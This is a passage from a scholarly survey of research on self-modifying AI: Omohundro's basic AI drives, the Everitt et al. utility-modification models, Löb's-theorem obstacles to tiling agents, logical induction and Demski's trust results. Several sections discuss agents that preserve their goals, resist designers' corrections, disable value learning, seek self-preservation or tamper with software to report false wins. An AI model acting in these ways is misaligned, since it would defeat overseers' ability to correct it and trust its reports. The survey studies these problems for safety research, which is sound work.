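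The computer scientist Steve Omohundro thought that self-improvement would also make an AI's goals more orderly. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on a design from John von Neumann's work in economics, an agent that maximises expected utility. He also predicted that they would develop drives for efficiency, self-preservation, acquiring resources and creativity. In a 2008 conference talk, *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), he gave the example of a program that plays both chess and checkers. It eventually has to decide which to play, so it needs a way to weigh one goal against the other, which a utility function provides.

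Inconsistent goals would put pressure on a program to change, according to a standard argument from economics. Suppose the timetable program prefers timetable A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will use a minute of computing time to switch to one it prefers. Starting with A, it switches to C, then to B, then back to A, wasting three minutes to end up where it began. A program that examined its own code could detect the waste and remove the loop in its preferences.

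However, the program could become consistent by dropping any one of the three preferences. Its favourite becomes B if it stops preferring A to B, C if it stops preferring B to C, and A if it stops preferring C to A. The pressure towards consistency doesn't determine which goal the program ends up with, so an AI might change its goals while making them consistent. Omohundro expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions once they had them, but an AI made from many rules of thumb might never have a single utility function.

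Later work stated more exactly when an agent will protect its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied an agent that can replace its utility function, or its policy (its rule for choosing actions), at every step. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and future steps count for less, by a factor γ for each step of delay. They compared three kinds of agent:

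- A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function, but predicts the future as if its current policy would stay in control after any change.
- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and predicts what its changed self will actually do.

The realistic agent values an action at time t as

Q = E[uₜ + γ × V(πₜ₊₁)]

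Here uₜ is the utility that the current utility function assigns to the next result, and V(πₜ₊₁) is the value it assigns to letting the new policy πₜ₊₁ act from then on.

Their example is a chess program that earns reward by winning. It discovers a bug in its text interface that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and honest play earns an average of 0.5 a step, for a total of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. With the new function, the program would have no reason to play well, so suppose it would earn only 0.1 a step as measured by the original function, or 1 in total.

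| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original utility function, in the situations it actually reaches. Hibbard had proved something similar in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), but his agent modified itself only when the change was strictly better. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers an agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

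These results support the argument about the pill, but they do not answer Yudkowsky's question about mistakes. The agent in the theorem knows exactly what each modification will do and calculates perfectly, so it cannot make a mistake when it rewrites itself. A realistic agent also resists designers who try to correct a badly chosen goal. If it learns its values by letting its utility function change with experience, it has an incentive to switch the learning off. The theorem also does not rule out the chess program tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins.

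### Hibbard on learned values and political oversight

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) disagreed with the institute about how to make AI safe. He predicted that the most powerful AIs would belong to corporations, which would make them value profit, and to governments, which would make them value political and military power. He wanted a public movement to demand regulation, with an agency to monitor AI development. He also complained that the institute had not rigorously defined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", so a rich organisation could interpret them to suit itself.

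*Creating Friendly AI* had already dismissed regulation, arguing that any rules Congress produced would probably be unworkable. It instead counted on the most advanced projects to attract the best researchers, who would be most likely to handle the problem well. In its reply to Hibbard, the institute asked him to draft an enforceable regulation. His objection is most relevant to the fourth of the 2005 problems, because a company could use the same mathematics to keep an AI loyal to its shareholders.

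Hibbard relied on reinforcement learning to give the AI its values, meaning that it would learn to act in ways that bring reward. In 2001 he had proposed rewarding an AI for human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky used this proposal as an example of failure in a 2006 chapter, asking whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard called the scenario contradictory because an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a person.

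Yudkowsky agreed that the AI could tell smiling people from smiley faces, but said this did not determine how it would classify them. Suppose its trainers mark three pictures of smiling people as good and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car as bad. "Smiling people are good" fits all the examples, and so does "smile shapes are good". The rules give different answers only for a smiley face, which was not among the examples. More computing power would not reveal which rule the trainers had in mind.

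By 2004 Hibbard had changed the design so that the AI would learn what happiness is from people's agreement or disagreement. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the AI might fill the galaxy with tiny speakers playing "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard replied that people almost all agree on what counts as a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would learn to classify as they do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them.

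Hibbard was right that such an AI could learn what people mean. Yudkowsky worried about whether the reward would depend on that meaning or on something that had merely accompanied it during training. Proofs about how an AI rewrites itself do not help with this, because an AI that has learned the wrong rule can preserve it perfectly.

Hibbard also doubted that anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought making friendliness "more likely" was about the best people could do. He found Yudkowsky's wish for a proof hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, because effective learners use random mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". Yudkowsky did not think reinforcement learning was adequate for intelligence, so he did not accept that a safe design had to accommodate it. Even with reinforcement learning, a fixed verifier could in principle screen any change, however random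 or crazy, provided that enough of the good changes came with proofs.

### What Gödel's and Rice's theorems forbid

Some critics argued that the institute's plan was mathematically impossible. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) objected that the planned proof would be subject to Gödel's theorem about unprovable truths. He added an argument from the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that a machine limited to a consistent formal system must be less capable than people, because people can see the truth of a statement that the machine cannot prove. On this view, an AI simple enough to be proved safe would be too limited to be a superintelligence.

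Gödel's theorem doesn't show that the particular statement the AI needs is unprovable. Peano arithmetic is incomplete, for example, but it can still prove that 0 + n = n for every n, as the small system in the first section could. Penrose's addition has a different weakness, which is that a person who concludes that the unprovable statement is true has to assume that the formal system is consistent. The machine can also prove that the statement is true if the system is consistent. Yudkowsky wrote to Legg on another mailing list that Gödel's theorem does not show that people can understand mathematical truths that AIs cannot.

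Legg had his own doubts about proof. In 2006 he thought he could outline an argument that nobody could prove an AI to be Friendly, but it turned out to be unsound. A related result in his doctoral thesis does hold. It shows that very powerful programs for predicting sequences must be complex and that, because of Gödel's incompleteness, mathematical analysis cannot discover them.

That is a serious obstacle to proving that an AI is both powerful and safe, but it does not rule out proving that the AI is safe regardless of its power. For example, engineers might prove that a program never installs a rewrite unless the verifier has accepted a proof, without knowing how capable the part that proposes rewrites is. Legg still took the risks of AI seriously despite his doubts about proof. Wood (2009) reports in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* that Legg ended a talk in London on 31 October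 2009 with a slide presenting a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s.

People also cited Rice's theorem against the plan, because it rules out a general procedure for deciding what arbitrary programs compute. For example, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly. Given any program M, one can build a program Q that receives two numbers, runs M, and returns the product of the numbers if M stops. Q multiplies correctly exactly when M stops, so a procedure that could check whether any program multiplies correctly could also decide whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

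Engineers nevertheless build chips that reliably multiply. Yudkowsky argued that they can do this because they choose a design they can understand, rather than starting with an arbitrary one and trying to predict what it does. Civil engineers do the same with bridges, and add a safety margin so they only need to show that a bridge will hold at least 30 tons.

A verifier for rewrites can work on the same principle. It accepts a program that comes with a valid proof and rejects everything else, including some safe programs. Rice's theorem permits this because the verifier does not have to judge every program correctly. The AI has to write its successors in a form that it can prove things about. The theorem does not determine how much capability the AI would lose by doing so, but Richard Loosemore and Goertzel thought it would lose a great deal.

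### Loosemore and Goertzel on unpredictable minds

Loosemore, an SL4 subscriber, based his criticism on complex systems. *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006) describes systems of many simple elements that exchange messages, adapt, and respond to the outside world. Such systems sometimes behave surprisingly or chaotically. Loosemore believed that intelligence was a complex system of this kind, and that nobody could therefore derive an AI's overall behaviour from the rules for its parts. If so, nobody could derive its friendliness either.

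The Game of Life, a mathematical game, shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Each square on a grid turns on or off depending on how many of its neighbours are on. Few people who read the rules would guess that some patterns crawl across the grid or can work as computers. Yet one can prove that the five-square pattern called a glider, if nothing disturbs it, moves one square diagonally every four steps. A system can be unpredictable as a whole and still have properties that people can prove. Yudkowsky's advice to choose a design one understands answers Loosemore only if some intelligent designs can be understood in this way. Loosemore claimed that none can, and neither of them could cite an existing AI as evidence.

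Goertzel, who had been the institute's director of research, objected in his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried in 2010. He wrote it after receiving many comments on his OpenCog project. Some commenters had told him that building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He used "Scary Idea" to mean the belief that advanced AGI will very probably end the human race unless it has a provably safe design or something close to one.

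Goertzel could not find a clear argument for it, so he reconstructed one. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random would probably not care about people. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI that started with roughly human values might soon lose them. Once AI reached a certain level, it would probably improve itself very rapidly, and if it did so without a provably Friendly design, it would probably not respect people's right to exist. Goertzel found the point about random minds plausible, but he thought human values were fairly robust, since they had changed many times and already took many forms. He also expected AI to become more capable gradually until it reached the level of a highly intelligent person.

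Goertzel also said that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, a draft reply on LessWrong, argued that an AI would be unfriendly by default. The disagreement is therefore about how accurately designers can build the mind they intend, which the size of the space of possible minds does not settle.

He doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible, for several reasons. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise. "Safety" is too vague to turn into an exact goal, and people understand their own values mostly through experience. He also thought any AGI running on a realistic amount of computing power would be somewhat unpredictable. He considered his own theoretical design, GOLEM, a possible route to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to build.

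Goertzel proposed learning from early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot servants. Researchers would study their ethics along with their intelligence and develop a theory from the results. People could then decide whether to go further, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. He argued that delay would also do harm, because advanced AGI could help cure diseases that were killing people every day.

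This plan is safe only if the early systems cannot improve themselves out of control. Goertzel was confident that they would not be intelligent enough to know how. EURISKO's failure to edit its own control loop supports him. LessWrong readers replied that he was generalising from people, and that human toddlers do turn themselves into adults. A better objection is that an AI need not be equally good at everything. A system with a toddler's grasp of the world might still be excellent at programming, the ability that matters most for rewriting code.

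Hanson, in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, was sceptical for different reasons. He doubted that one unnoticed machine could take over the world within a month, and thought that even if one could, its makers would have little chance of constraining it with a provably friendly design. He agreed with much of the stability claim's prediction, since he expected competition to produce future minds whose values differed from ours, but he found this acceptable, if not ideal, because our values differ from our ancestors' too.

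### Who has to supply the proof?

Goertzel wrote as if Yudkowsky required designers to prove in advance that their AGI would never stray far from its original goal. Some LessWrong readers thought he had misunderstood Yudkowsky. As they saw it, the AI would do the proving before each change it made to itself, and the designers needed to understand human values deeply but did not need to prove the AI harmless.

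The 2005 definition requires the AI to prove that each rewrite keeps the invariant, because the designers cannot foresee rewrites that the AI has not yet invented. The designers must supply the invariant, the formal system and a first version that follows the rule Yudkowsky outlined in 2004, which is to build only successors that provably obey the invariant and the rule itself. If that first version is sound, the designers have a guarantee that covers all the rewrites without having examined any of them, although Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the proofs the AI must produce.

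Neither the AI nor its designers can prove that the invariant is a good one. Many of Goertzel's objections, including the vagueness of "safety", apply to the choice of invariant and to the link between the machine and the outside world. They are weaker against the narrower task of proving that new code pursues the same formal goal as the old. But Yudkowsky's definition required assurance of Friendliness as a whole, so Goertzel had not simply misread him.

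Omohundro later argued for a similar division of work. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that people specify the requirements and advanced AI help prove that systems meet them. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They may well be right, since it is hard to see what else could count as a guarantee, but their claim doesn't settle how much safety people could achieve without one.

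### Karnofsky's doubts about relying on a theory

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was considering whether donors should fund the institute. In May 2011 he asked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the institute, whether it had produced any papers or tools that would help make AI friendly. Tallinn said that he knew only part of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem (transcript in Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011).

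A year later, Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong. He argued that a theory of Friendliness might contain a mistake that even very intelligent and careful people had missed. If they built a powerful agent and let it act on the theory, the mistake could be disastrous. He thought it would be safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which finds a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. People could use such tools to test an idea before relying on it.

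Yudkowsky replied that a driver can judge a route because everyone knows what a good route is. A much more intelligent system might propose plans that people could not evaluate, and it would still need some standard for choosing which plans to show them. This is a strong reply to the suggestion about tools, but it does not remove Karnofsky's original worry, because a verifier cannot detect when its users have asked it to check the wrong thing.

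In his reply to the LessWrong post about the institute's plan, Yudkowsky defended the pursuit of proof partly as a discipline. He argued that someone content with a design that seems 40% likely to work will never study the problem closely enough to discover that the real chance is almost zero. He advised people to isolate a smaller problem and find a solution they could know was correct. By October 2013, when Karnofsky questioned him about strategy again, he had adopted this approach for the institute's research. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said his next task was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible.

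## 2012 onwards: Agents that can approve their own successors

The difficulty Yudkowsky raised on SL4 in 2004 concerned the Gödel machine, which accepts a rewrite only after comparing expected utilities. In 2012 and 2013, he and Herreshoff restated it for a much simpler agent, with help from Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at two workshops. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, describes the aim as finding a decision pattern that reproduces itself. An agent that follows the pattern should approve building another agent with the same rule and goal, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The obstacle takes only a few lines to derive for this simpler agent, and it is easier to see what is lost with each workaround.

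### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent, A, has a goal G and a formal system T that includes arithmetic and a description of A's surroundings. A takes an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. Suppose A draws up railway timetables, and G is that no two trains are ever on the same stretch of track at once. A publishes a timetable only after proving in T that publishing it will cause no such conflict.

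A can also build a successor, B, and hand the railway over to it. Building B is an action like any other, so A needs a proof that it leads to G. B follows the same rule and uses the same T. With □P again meaning "T has a proof of P", A would like to reason as follows about any action b that B might take:

1. If B takes b, then □(b → G), because B acts only on such proofs.
2. □(b → G) → (b → G), because whatever T proves is true.
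3. If B takes b, then b → G, from lines 1 and 2.
4. If B takes b, then G, from line 3.

A can prove line 1 by reading B's code. By Löb's theorem, however, T proves line 2 only if it already proves b → G. A would therefore have to prove in advance that every action B might take is good, which is the work it was delegating to B.

This is the Löbian obstacle. It matters because A usually cannot predict what B will do, so A has to approve B on general grounds, such as B's goal and the rule B follows. If A could predict all of B's moves, B would be no more intelligent than A. The 2013 paper calls this limit the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of portraying characters far more intelligent than their author.

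The obstacle arises even if B is an exact copy of A, or is A itself tomorrow. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of the world it reasons about must treat its future self as another part of the environment. Under the rule above, such an agent could not even justify leaving itself switched on.

### A chain of weaker systems

A can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Yudkowsky had described a two-step version of this in 2004, and it extends to a chain of any finite length. Start with a system T₀, and make each later system by adding axioms which state that the previous one is sound:

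Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + (□ₙP → P) for every statement P

Here □ₙP means that Tₙ proves P. Suppose A uses T₁ and B uses T₀. Line 2 of the argument becomes □₀(b → G) → (b → G), which is an axiom of T₁, so A can complete the argument and build B. Löb's theorem does not block the argument, because neither system has to prove its own soundness.

Each handover uses up one level. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a line of 100 successors, using T₉₉ down to T₀, and the last one cannot approve another. Each successor is also weaker at mathematics than the one before because it has fewer axioms, which is odd for an AI that is supposed to be improving itself.

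Starting at an infinite level does not remove the limit. An agent whose system contained every Tₙ could choose a successor at any finite level, such as the millionth, but each later successor would still need a lower level than the one before. The same is true of higher infinite levels, because levels beyond the finite ones are labelled with ordinal numbers, and every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

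In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a step of this kind in HOL4, a working proof assistant. The software can accept a statement because it has proved that a proof of the statement exists. They had to assume an extra axiom about very large infinite sets, and repeating the step requires a hierarchy of such axioms.

### The button that nobody presses

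The chain would never run out if each system in an infinite sequence could prove the next one sound. Löb's theorem does not immediately rule this out, because no system would have to prove its own soundness. But Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that no system in such a sequence has axioms that are all true of the ordinary numbers. Each system may be free of contradictions, but its axioms can all be true only in a "nonstandard" world with extra numbers that come after 0, 1, 2 and all the rest.

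Yudkowsky showed in 2013 what this error could do to an agent. Suppose the agent's goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. Each day's agent can press the button or leave it to the next day's agent, which uses the next system in the sequence. Today's agent can reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that its action leads to somebody pressing the button.
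2. It will find at least one such action, since it can press the button itself.
3. Its proofs are sound, so if I leave the button alone today, somebody will press it.

Today's agent has therefore proved that the goal will be achieved if it leaves the button alone, so its rule allows it to. Every later agent can reason the same way. Each has a proof that somebody will press the button, but nobody ever does. In the nonstandard world, somebody presses it on a day numbered with one of the extra numbers, which comes after every day that will actually arrive.

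The descending chain avoids this procrastination paradox. An agent at level 100 can leave the button to an agent at level 99, and so on. But the agent at level 0 cannot prove that its successor would press the button, so it has to press it itself, which limits the delay to 100 days.

Fallenstein and Soares focused their 2014 paper on two failures. In their model, an agent that trusts its successors too much can put off an important task forever, while one that trusts them too little cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites. They argued that the same problems would arise outside their formalism.

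### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein found a compromise called parametric polymorphism, in which successors can keep the same formal system indefinitely. It adds a symbol κ (kappa) to the system, standing for some whole number that nobody specifies. It also replaces full trust with a weaker rule, for every statement φ about κ:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

If the system proves something about κ, an agent may conclude the same thing about κ − 1, provided κ is not 0. For example, if the system proves that the railway will be safe for κ days, the agent may conclude that it will be safe for κ − 1 days.

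Suppose the timetable agent takes an action only if it can prove that the trains will then be safe for κ days, counting today. It is considering a successor that will take over tomorrow and follow the same rule. It can reason as follows:

1. If κ = 0, there are no days to check.
2. If κ > 0, the successor will act only on a proof that the trains will be safe for κ days, starting tomorrow.
3. By the weaker rule, they will be safe for κ − 1 days, starting tomorrow.
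4. I have already proved that today is safe, which makes κ days in all.

The agent can build the successor, and the successor can use the same argument to approve a successor of its own. The conclusion holds whatever number κ stands for, so the trains are safe for any finite number of days.

Although full trust leads to contradiction, the weaker rule can be shown to be sound by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the rule has no effect, so everything the system proves is true for that value. This makes the rule true when κ is 1, because it then implies only that proved statements hold when κ is 0. The system's theorems are therefore also true when κ is 1, which makes the rule true when κ is 2, and so on.

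The drawback is that the agent never fully trusts its successor. The system cannot prove that κ > 0, so if the successor proves an ordinary theorem that does not mention κ, the agent can conclude only that the theorem is true if κ > 0.

The method also suits some goals better than others. It works for avoiding collisions because one safe day followed by κ − 1 safe days makes κ safe days. The corresponding goal for the button is that somebody presses it within κ days of today. If κ is 0, somebody has to press it today, so the agent cannot prove that waiting is acceptable. It presses the button at once and avoids the paradox, but it would do so even if it had a good reason to wait until tomorrow.

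### Other ways to ask for less

The mathematician Nik Weaver responded to the 2013 paper within months. His *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two of its constructions for an endless line of agents, in which each agent can justify activating the next and their mathematical power never falls below a set level. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a "nonstandard flavor". He proposes letting the second agent think but not act. In a self-modifying machine, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. This makes the problem easier because the first agent no longer has to approve in advance whatever the second might do, but the part of the machine that acts never improves.

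*Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a LessWrong post from 2017, presents an even simpler version of the problem. A program X may receive an offer of chocolate, which it should always accept, or the code of another program Y, which it can accept as its successor. X loses if it or any later successor refuses chocolate. Wei Dai suggested that X should accept Y if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that Y always accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would accept.

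Under this rule, X can accept a copy of itself, because the copy's code plainly accepts chocolate and the copy obviously accepts only successors that X would accept. As in his 2004 proposal for replacing a proof verifier, Dai had found a way to compare two programs without proving the formal system sound. But a successor can never accept a program that its predecessor would reject, so the standard can never get broader. The toy problem is also easier than the original because Y's response to chocolate is obvious from its code. An agent that chooses its actions by searching for proofs is much harder to predict.

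In *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), Payor gets a basic form of tiling by having a program prove that safety proofs will exist in the future, instead of proving safety directly. Payor expects the method to be brittle and credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier.

The obstacle also affects standard models of knowledge and belief. The proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about provability, and many models make the same assumptions about an ideal reasoner: it believes whatever it can prove, it combines its beliefs to reach conclusions, and when it believes something, it believes that it believes it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these models become inconsistent if the reasoner can form sentences about its own beliefs. For example, a reasoner that believes it will never believe 0 = 1 ends up believing 0 = 1, just as a formal system that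 proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1. Any logic that avoids the problem has to weaken at least one of the usual assumptions about ideal reasoners, and the paper offers two that do.

### From proof to probability

A real timetable program cannot prove that a new timetable will work, because signals fail and drivers fall ill. It has to use probabilities, and the methods above are hard to extend to them. The abstract of the 2013 paper calls its own extension "very crude" and leaves open how a self-modifying agent that uses probabilities should make decisions.

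One reason is that a proof stays valid when new information arrives, while a probability may change. Relying on probabilities therefore undermines the arrangement in which a small verifier checks the suggestions of a large, obscure program. A valid proof is equally good whichever program found it. But if the verifier has to estimate the probability that a rewrite will help, the program that suggests the rewrite could mislead it by selecting the evidence. The program might present 50 days on which the rewrite did well and omit 50 on which it did badly. The verifier's estimate would then be far too high, even though all the evidence it saw was genuine.

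An agent with limited computing power cannot consider every action to find the best one, and it is also unclear what standard it should use instead. It could accept any action that is good enough, but the agents that never press the button follow this kind of rule. Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's rule for deciding when to switch to new code left too much unspecified.

Fallenstein and Soares raised a more basic objection in *Vingean Reflection* (2015). An agent that maximises expected utility in the usual way works out the consequences of each available action, and the consequences of building a successor include everything the successor will do. The standard theory therefore assumes that the agent can predict its successor in detail, contrary to the Vingean principle. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on agents that rely on proofs because they considered it the best model available,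 though they doubted that a real AI would base its behaviour entirely on proofs. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), which set out the institute's plans for mathematical research, also included the topic.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

An agent that trusts its own probabilities has to be able to reason about them. Let P(φ) be the probability it assigns to φ. Ideally, whenever P(φ) had some value, the agent would be certain that P(φ) had that value. But consider a sentence S that states "P(S) is less than 1":

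- If P(S) is less than 1, the agent is certain that it is. This is what S states, so the agent should be certain of S, and P(S) should be 1.
- If P(S) is 1, the agent is certain that it is. The agent should therefore be certain that S is false, and P(S) should be 0.

Neither case is possible. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013), in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, solved this by allowing the agent an arbitrarily small error. Their reflection principle states that for any rational numbers a and b:

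if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

If P(φ) is actually 0.7, the agent is certain that it is between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.699 and 0.701, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. The agent can assign S a probability of 1. For any number below 1, such as 0.999, it is then certain that P(S) is greater than that number, but it is also certain that P(S) is less than 1. The agent is therefore wrong about its own probability for S, but by less than any positive amount one could name.

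Christiano and colleagues proved that probabilities satisfying this principle exist and are consistent with one another, but the proof does not give a practical way to calculate them. Fallenstein showed in 2014 that the principle does not prevent procrastination, so an agent using it might still put off pressing the button forever.

### Logical induction

In 2016, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which gives a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. They imagined a market in which traders can buy a share in any statement. A share pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, and its price on a given day is the statement's probability. A separate program gradually proves theorems, which settle some of the bets.

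The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on past prices. They must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses are bounded. A logical inductor is a process that sets prices no efficient trader can exploit.

Suppose the market considers one statement after another of the form "the nth digit of π is 7", for larger and larger n. About one in ten seems to be true, and no efficient program can tell which. If the market always priced shares at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share in each statement. It would receive 20 cents every time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. The trader could exploit the market, so a logical inductor must eventually set its prices close to 10 cents.

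The procedure includes more traders each day and gives each a budget that limits its losses. It then searches for prices at which the traders' combined orders cannot make a significant profit, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

A logical inductor also trusts its own later judgements. Let Pₙ be its probabilities on day n, and let m be a later day. As n grows, the inductor comes to satisfy:

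Pₙ(φ is true and Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p × Pₙ(Pₘ(φ) > p)

The sign ≳ means that the left side is at least as large as the right, apart from an error that shrinks towards zero. Suppose the inductor assigns a 40% chance to giving φ a probability above 0.9 next year. Today it should then assign a probability of at least about 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% to both this happening and φ being true. If it learned only that its later probability for φ would be above 0.9, its current probability for φ would become at least about 90%. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cut-off at p with a gradual one, to avoid paradoxes like the one about S.

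The inductor also avoids part of the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. On day n, it can assign a probability to the claim that its formal system has no proof of a contradiction within some length limit, which may grow extremely fast with n. If the system is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows. The inductor does not need to prove the system consistent, because any trader that kept betting on a contradiction would lose money.

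A logical inductor forms beliefs but has no goal and no rule for choosing between actions. An agent that used one would also need to estimate what would happen if it took actions it will not take, and the market has no way to settle bets about those outcomes. The self-trust property applies to later days of the same process, so it does not directly cover a successor with different code.

The theory also does not show how to build a practical reasoner. The procedure needs far too much computing power to be useful. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no general estimate of how long that takes, so its early probabilities can be almost anything.

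### Tiling without proofs

Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, returned to tiling, using expected utility instead of proofs. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he says a colleague had already found a limited tiling result for agents that use logical induction. In the discussion of the post, he says he has lost interest in approaches built around Löb's theorem because results about probability look strong enough to him and need less suspicious solutions.

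*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. A property tiles if the agent at earlier times trusts the agent at later times to keep it. Many ordinary decision rules fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict you perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask you for $10. On tails, they give you $100 if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 on average. But once you have seen heads, paying costs you $10 and gains you nothing. An agent that decides again after seeing the coin will refuse, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay.

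Wei Dai's updateless decision theory avoids this conflict. Its agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it observed anything, so it pays the $10 without having to rewrite itself. The later of Dai's two versions chooses a complete policy at the start, with a response to every possible observation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as the environment rewards it only for what it does and not for how it thinks. Under that condition, any policy that includes self-modification has a counterpart that behaves the same way and earns the same reward without it.

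That result is easy to prove, but it has little to do with trust. The agent has already settled everything its later self will do, so nobody is left to trust. Dai's earlier version is closer to the Vingean principle, because it chooses a response to one observation at a time:

π(o) = the action a that maximises E[u | π(o) = a]

Here π is the agent's policy, o is an observation, u is utility, and E is the expected value under the agent's original beliefs. This agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses either a green or a red button on each of two turns. It knows which turn it is on, but on the second turn it doesn't remember its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it believes there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other turn, the expected value of pressing red is 0.8 × $5 = $4, and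 that of pressing green is only 0.2 × $10 = $2. It therefore presses red, although it would do better to rewrite itself to press green both times.

Demski and colleagues therefore assume that such coordination failures don't occur. They also limit each self-modification to changing one response, and don't allow it to set off further modifications. Suppose the timetable program can fix today how it will respond to a blocked line tomorrow, or can leave the choice until then. The proof compares the two options in steps:

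1. Fixing a response is worth the same as not fixing it and choosing that response tomorrow anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of an action today and a response tomorrow.
3. The agent expects its usual rule to choose a response tomorrow that does at least as well as the one in the best combination.
4. Fixing the response is therefore worth no more than the best action that leaves the choice until tomorrow.

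The agent needs to know only that it will use the same decision rule tomorrow, not what it will choose. This improves on the proof-based agents of 2013 because the theorem covers uncertain outcomes and Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

But step 3 requires a great deal of self-knowledge. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The agent must also reason about its own probabilities, which could bring back the paradoxes that Christiano and colleagues had dealt with. The theorem shows that an agent has no reason to interfere with its own later choices, but does not establish when the agent should trust a more intelligent successor that reasons differently. Demski and colleagues present their results as sketches and think realistic theorems are still a long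 way off.

An unsigned web page, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to relax the assumption behind step 3. If the agent overestimates by at most ε the loss from leaving the choice until tomorrow, then fixing the response today can look at most ε better than waiting. This is easy to check because the original proof uses the assumption only once. The page also argues that the average error shrinks as the agent learns, but that requires further assumptions about how accurately the agent learns the value of its choices.

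Demski and colleagues hoped to use logical induction for a more realistic theorem, but found two difficulties. An updateless agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's original beliefs are nearly arbitrary. The agent also has to consider every belief state it might reach by thinking longer, and a full description of one such state is much larger than any statement the inductor currently assigns a probability to. Sam Eisenstat proposed a modified logical induction that deals with the second difficulty. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few additional conditions would give a good tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

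Their theorem treats self-modification as a special kind of action that always works as intended. Demski reports in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) that a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, drops this assumption and allows for a chance that any action disrupts the agent's own computation. He calls the paper an incremental improvement. His work has since moved closer to the situation at AI companies. According to *Abram Demski*, a page by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he now uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when one should trust the other.

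### The limits of an automatic gate

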